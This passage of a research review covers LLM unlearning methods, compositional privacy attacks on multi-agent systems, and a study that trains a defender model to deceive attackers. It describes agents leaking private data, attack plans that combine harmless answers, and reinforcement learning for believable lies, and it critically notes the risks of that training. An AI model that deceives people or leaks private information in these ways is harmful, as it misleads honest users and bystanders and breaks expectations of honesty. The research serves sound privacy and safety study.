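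Patil and colleagues tested UPCORE against rephrased questions and role-playing prompts, such as one asking the model to answer as a geography teacher. UPCORE again had the highest AUC. Both tests measure only the model's outputs. The researchers didn't run the logit-lens attacks from Patil's earlier papers, so a fact counted as forgotten could still be in the model's hidden states.

There is good reason to suspect that some deleted answers can still be recovered from a model's hidden states after UPCORE. Gradient ascent has essentially the same objective as Fact Erasure, and the Head Projection attack succeeded on 30% of the answers after Fact Erasure in UnLOK-VQA. Reisizadeh and colleagues also found hidden-state leakage after NPO. UPCORE drops outliers from the data but doesn't change the objective, so it has no obvious way to prevent this leakage.

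### Later work on selecting data

Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, found that a developer can often discard far more than 10%. One of their tests used WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions. Unlearning the full set of biology texts raised the error rate to 69%, close to the 75% expected from guessing. Unlearning a random 5% of them, with enough extra training, raised it to 72%. Using only keywords from the texts produced most of the effect.

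This supports the idea that forgetting spreads to dropped data, but it also raises the question of whether careful selection is worth the effort. Pal and colleagues compared random choice with three more elaborate methods and concluded that the gains were marginal. Their table includes an exception with NPO and 5% of the biology texts, where random choice left a general knowledge score of 54.1 and two of the other methods left 56.2 and 56.6. They didn't test UPCORE, so their results don't contradict its advantage over random dropping.

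They also found that, in some tests, models unlearned on a small subset recovered the forgotten knowledge faster during later training on unrelated data, which is a privacy risk. They suspect small subsets work because the texts in these benchmarks overlap so much. Records of unrelated people would overlap less.

*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) selects data differently, removing the unwanted samples that least resemble the data to keep. UPCORE might leave some of these samples undeleted because they are outliers. The conference version, *Selective Data Removal for Distributional Machine Unlearning*, reports that achieving effects such as halving accuracy on the unwanted data requires 15–82% less deletion with this method than removing everything. Halving accuracy could be useful for toxic language, but not for a home address.

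All these methods require a forget set that someone has already assembled. Bushipaka, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *GRACE* that a real request may contain only a few examples of what the model should forget. GRACE computes the average gradient for those examples and searches the training data for a small group whose combined gradients match it. It then subtracts the part of each gradient that points in the forget direction and uses what remains to pick a varied retain set. In most of their tests, GRACE preserved more utility than earlier selection methods while forgetting a similar amount. It could help a developer find the data for UPCORE to prune, but it requires access to the training data.

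A developer might also want to estimate the damage before changing the model. To study this, *PreUnlearn* (2026) varies the subject of the forget set while keeping the model and unlearning method fixed. It measures loss on the forget set separately from loss on closely related passages, where UPCORE did worst.

### Deleting medical records

Patil returned to images and text in *Hierarchy-Aware Multimodal Unlearning for Medical AI* (Wu, Patil and colleagues, 2025), as joint first author with Fengli Wu. Bansal listed the paper among the lab's new publications in July 2026. It deals with nested records. A hospital has patients, each patient has imaging studies, and each study has a report with several sections. Deleting one patient should remove all of that patient's studies without affecting other patients at the same hospital.

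Their benchmark, MedForget, contains 20,480 questions about real chest X-rays and reports from 64 de-identified patients, whom the researchers assigned to eight invented institutions. They also proposed CHIP, a method for deleting a patient's information from a model. CHIP averages the model's internal activity for that patient's records and subtracts the average for other patients at the same institution. The difference should be specific to the patient, and CHIP removes the corresponding directions from the weights without further training.

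For the deletion of whole institutions, Wu and colleagues also compared CHIP with a model retrained without the deleted data, a comparison missing from Patil's earlier deletion papers. On written answers about the deleted institutions, where lower scores mean better forgetting, the retrained model scored 19.1 out of 100 and CHIP scored 38.6. On data the model should have kept, the retrained model scored 97.6 and CHIP only 53.2. Part of that loss was deliberate, because the team tuned every method to score between about 45 and 60 on retained data to compare forgetting fairly.

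Of the five methods tested, CHIP had the largest gap between retained and forgotten data, but the gap was 14.6 points, compared with 78.5 for retraining. After CHIP, the model still answered 98.2% of multiple-choice questions about the deleted institutions correctly, compared with 68.6% for the retrained model.

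## Private information that leaks through conversation

Deleting information from a model's weights can't protect a private fact that was never stored there. Companies are starting to use groups of AI agents, models that can look things up and exchange messages, and to give each agent its own records. Someone who questions several agents can piece together a private fact that isn't in any of the records. The only thing left to delete would be the records themselves, which the agents need for their ordinary work.

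Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, named this problem compositional privacy leakage, in which answers that are each harmless alone combine to reveal a private fact. The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) requires at least two answers for a leak to count as compositional, and classifies deducing a secret from a single response as inference. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, trace the idea, which predates language models, to the "mosaic effect" in intelligence work, where unclassified pieces add up to classified information, and to attacks that identify people by matching separate, harmless datasets.

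### How three harmless answers expose John

In Patil and colleagues' example, one agent can look up a customer's name from their customer number. A second agent has a list of purchases by customer number, and a third has insurance claims that connect products with health conditions.

The attacker asks the second agent about purchases and finds a customer who bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit. The first agent supplies the name, John. The claims link these products to heart conditions but include no heart diagnosis for John. The attacker concludes that John is privately checking for an undiagnosed heart problem. John might have bought the kit for a parent, but an insurer or employer who drew the same conclusion could still act on it.

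Patil and colleagues write the secret as s\* = g(S^A), where S^A is the attacker's background knowledge plus all the questions and answers so far, and g is the reasoning that combines them. Each defending agent knows what kind of records the others keep but not what is in them, so an agent that checks only its own answer has no reason to refuse.

### Testing agents that hold separate records

The experiment used 119 invented scenarios, each with a sensitive conclusion to protect and a benign one that the agents should help someone reach. Reaching either conclusion required answers from several agents. The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and the defenders ran on Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.

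Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario. One plan was to find out which employees flew to Honolulu, how each trip was paid for, who the employees were and whether a manager had approved the trips. The attacker turned each plan into questions and asked them one at a time.

They compared several defences:

- With plain step-by-step reasoning, a defender considers only its own records and the question.
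- A stronger version also has a list of sensitive combinations and the attacker's earlier questions.
- In the theory-of-mind defence, the defender estimates what the attacker knows and wants. Its prompt asks whether the questions so far are an attempt to collect all or most of a listed combination.
- In the consensus defence, the defenders pool their records of what the attacker asked and what they answered, then vote. A single vote to block is enough.
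- In self-voting, one defender votes several times, and again a single vote to block is enough.

The first figure in the table is the share of sensitive conclusions the attacker failed to reach, and the second is the share of benign conclusions that were reached.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
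| Reasoning with list and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
| Consensus | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Patil and colleagues say the weak baseline blocks 31–39% of sensitive queries on Qwen and Gemini, but the 39% comes from Gemini with the list and history, not from plain reasoning.

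Even 31% probably overstates what plain reasoning achieved. On Qwen, the attacker failed to reach 31.1% of the sensitive conclusions, and the same share of benign requests failed. On Gemini, both failure rates were 34.1%. These defenders apparently didn't distinguish sensitive requests from benign ones, so most of the "blocked" cases may be conversations that went wrong. GPT-5 did distinguish between them, even without help.

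The theory-of-mind defence stopped most attacks but refused more legitimate requests, especially on Gemini. Consensus balanced the two better on Qwen and Gemini. On the strictest measure, which counts a scenario only if the benign request succeeds and the matching sensitive one fails, its best result was 61.8%, on Gemini.

### Why the defences may be harder to use in practice

Supplying the plan was a reasonable way to estimate the worst case, since a poor planner could make the defenders look good. But the results therefore don't measure how often a real attacker would think of the right questions. The synthetic tables also fit together neatly, whereas real records have missing entries and inconsistent names.

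The list of sensitive combinations gives the defenders a bigger advantage. Someone has to know in advance that purchases, names and claims are dangerous together, and a company that knew this could restrict access in other ways. GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of attacks with just the list and the question history, and asking it to model the attacker added only about two points. Qwen gained almost nothing from the list and history until the theory-of-mind prompt specified what to check for.

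It is also unclear how much collaboration contributes to the consensus defence's results. On Qwen, self-voting averaged slightly higher than consensus across the two figures (78.7% against 78.4%), though consensus was ahead on the other two models. Consensus also requires the defenders to share their conversation histories, which would be difficult between companies. The shared log would combine many of the fragments that separate storage was meant to keep apart. An attacker who used a new account for each question could leave no history to share.

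Later work with the same scenarios gives another reason for caution. *PrivAct* (2026) describes a way of training models to respect privacy and tests it on defenders built from Llama-3.1-8B. By the strictest measure, these defenders scored 42.4% with step-by-step reasoning alone and between 44.3% and 46.3% after the privacy training. In the original experiment, Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, scored only 21.7% with step-by-step reasoning alone. Because the larger model would be expected to do better, such a large gap suggests that the scores depend heavily on details of the setup.

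Theory-of-mind prompting also worked well in an independent test. In *SOTOPIA-TOM*, YS, Wang and colleagues (2026) put three to five agents in each of 160 workplace scenarios and told each agent what it could share and with whom. Prompting GPT-4o to track the other agents' beliefs cut its rate of serious privacy violations from 9.9% to 2.7%. It also raised a combined score for privacy and useful cooperation from 15% to 40%, so here the agents became more useful as well as more discreet. The best model tested, GPT-5, reached only 62% on the combined score.

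### Leaks without an attacker

A defence that looks for bad intentions can't stop leaks that happen without them. Qiao and colleagues studied a single agent that combines information from several tools while doing a legitimate task. In their example, a user asks for a weekly expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card identifying the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search about non-compete agreements. It then sends the user's manager a report suggesting that the user is looking for another job.

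Across 1,000 synthetic tasks of this kind, six models completed 98.0% on average and leaked the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The researchers designed every task to make a leak possible, so the figure doesn't estimate how often leaks happen in real use. Prompting the models to take more care helped only a little.

Agents also give secrets away directly. On *MAGPIE*, a benchmark of 200 collaborative tasks in which private information is essential to the work, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, despite explicit instructions not to. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) reports that 60.5% of 311 first-time disclosures came between the first and third turns, in conversations of up to 20 turns. A defence that waits for a suspicious pattern of questions would act too late to prevent many of these disclosures, though it could still stop an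 attacker who has to collect individually harmless pieces of information one by one.

### Misleading the attacker instead of refusing

An agent that refuses to answer reveals that it is protecting something, and the attacker can then change tactics or start a new conversation. In *Playing Along* (April 2026), Xiao, Patil (an equal first author) and colleagues trained a defender to act as a double agent that appears to cooperate while leading the attacker to a false answer.

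In their task, the secret is a person's place in an organisation. Diana, for instance, works in the Operations division, the Support department and the Escalation team. The attacker and the defender both know the full list of divisions, departments and teams. The attacker may also know part of the answer, such as "Operations", but the defender isn't told which part. If the defender claims that Diana works in Research, an attacker who knows she works in Operations will spot the lie, so a convincing false answer has to be a real team within Operations.

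The attacker, a Gemini 3 Flash model, keeps a trust score that starts at 5. Contradictions and evasive answers lower it, and at zero the attacker declares that it has detected a defender. The defender wins if the attacker ends the conversation satisfied with a wrong answer, without learning any new true information.

In one successful conversation, the defender asked what the attacker already knew about an employee called Chloe. The attacker mentioned the Quantum Systems division, and the defender gave a false department and team within it. In a failed conversation, the defender immediately placed Carlos at the wrong company, mistook the attacker's polite reply for trust, and added more false details until the trust score reached zero.

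Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns more reward more likely. The model had eight conversations for each of 225 training scenarios. They used two rewards, separately and together. The fooling reward was 1 if the defender won and 0 otherwise. The theory-of-mind reward was 1 if another model judged that the defender had correctly worked out what the attacker knew at the start.

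The table gives results on 75 new scenarios. About two-thirds were hard ones, in which the attacker already knew part of the answer.

| Defender | Fooled attacker, hard scenarios | Fooled attacker, all scenarios | Identified attacker's prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 34.4% | 57.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 26.7% | 51.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 13.2% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
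| Qwen3-14B, fooling reward | 34.4% | 46.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, theory-of-mind reward | 40.6% | 43.6% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, both rewards | 42.4% | 51.3% | 58.7% |

Training made a small Qwen model better than two much larger models in the hard scenarios, but Gemini 3 Pro still led overall. The comparison favours Qwen, which was trained against the same attacker, while the larger models were only prompted. Gemini did slightly better in hard scenarios against an attacker that repeated its questions from different angles (35.4% to 31.2%). The trained Qwen model did much better against one that pretended to know more than it did (34.4% to 20.8%).

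### Why each skill improved the other

Rewarding the defender only for fooling the attacker also made it better at identifying what the attacker knew. Rewarding it only for theory of mind tripled its success at fooling the attacker in hard scenarios, even though that reward did not depend on whether the attacker believed the lie. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern with Ministral-3-14B, a model from another developer.

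To check that knowledge of the attacker was responsible, they added the attacker's prior knowledge to the prompt of an untrained Qwen defender. Its success rate in hard scenarios rose from 16.7% to 59.4%. The same change raised Gemini 3 Pro's success rate across all scenarios from 58.7% to 99.3%. This is better evidence than the training results because nothing else about the defender changed.

The defender can still improve at one skill without improving at the other. When the team trained it for 50% longer on theory of mind alone, its overall fooling rate fell to 26.0%, below the untrained model's rate, because it did little except ask questions.

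Part of the benefit may also come from how the attacker was set up. According to the attacker's notes in the Chloe conversation, its guidelines called for revealing one piece of knowledge if asked while trust was high. A defender that learns to ask would do well against such an attacker, but a real attacker might reveal nothing. The setup doesn't explain all of the benefit, since the model trained with both rewards also fooled 40.6% of attackers that had been warned about defenders' tactics.

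### The objection to training a model to deceive

A model that has learned to find out what someone believes and then tell a convincing lie could use the skill on anyone. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that training on bad answers in a narrow field can make a model dishonest more generally, and that making 1% of the training data misaligned reduced honest behaviour by over 20%. Those experiments trained models on harmful examples rather than on a defensive role with a stated purpose, so the effect might not carry over. Xiao and colleagues measured fooling and theory of mind but did not measure whether their defenders became less honest in other conversations.

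In their ethics statement, they take no position on whether models should mislead other agents and leave that decision to model providers. They acknowledge that someone could train an attacker in the same way. They also argue that their training adds no unique capability, because language models can already produce misleading information easily and do so whenever they hallucinate.

That last reply is weak because it is true only of lies nobody can check. In an early version of the task without a shared list of possible answers, Gemini 3 Pro fooled the attacker every time. But the training was meant to make lies believable to someone who knows part of the truth and can check them, and in those cases it raised Qwen's success from 13.2% to 42.4%.

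The main results don't measure how much better deception protects a secret than refusing does, so they don't show whether deception is worth this risk. A defender told to refuse fooled the attacker only 0.3% of the time in hard scenarios, but a refusal can keep a secret without fooling anyone.

Xiao and colleagues also assume that every questioner is an attacker. They suggest that a separate classifier could identify hostile users and switch the double agent on only for them. If the classifier flagged an honest user by mistake, that user would get a believable false answer and have no reason to look elsewhere, whereas a refusal would at least make the problem obvious. The lie could also harm a bystander. To convince a stalker who knows the area, a false home address has to exist, and someone else may live there.
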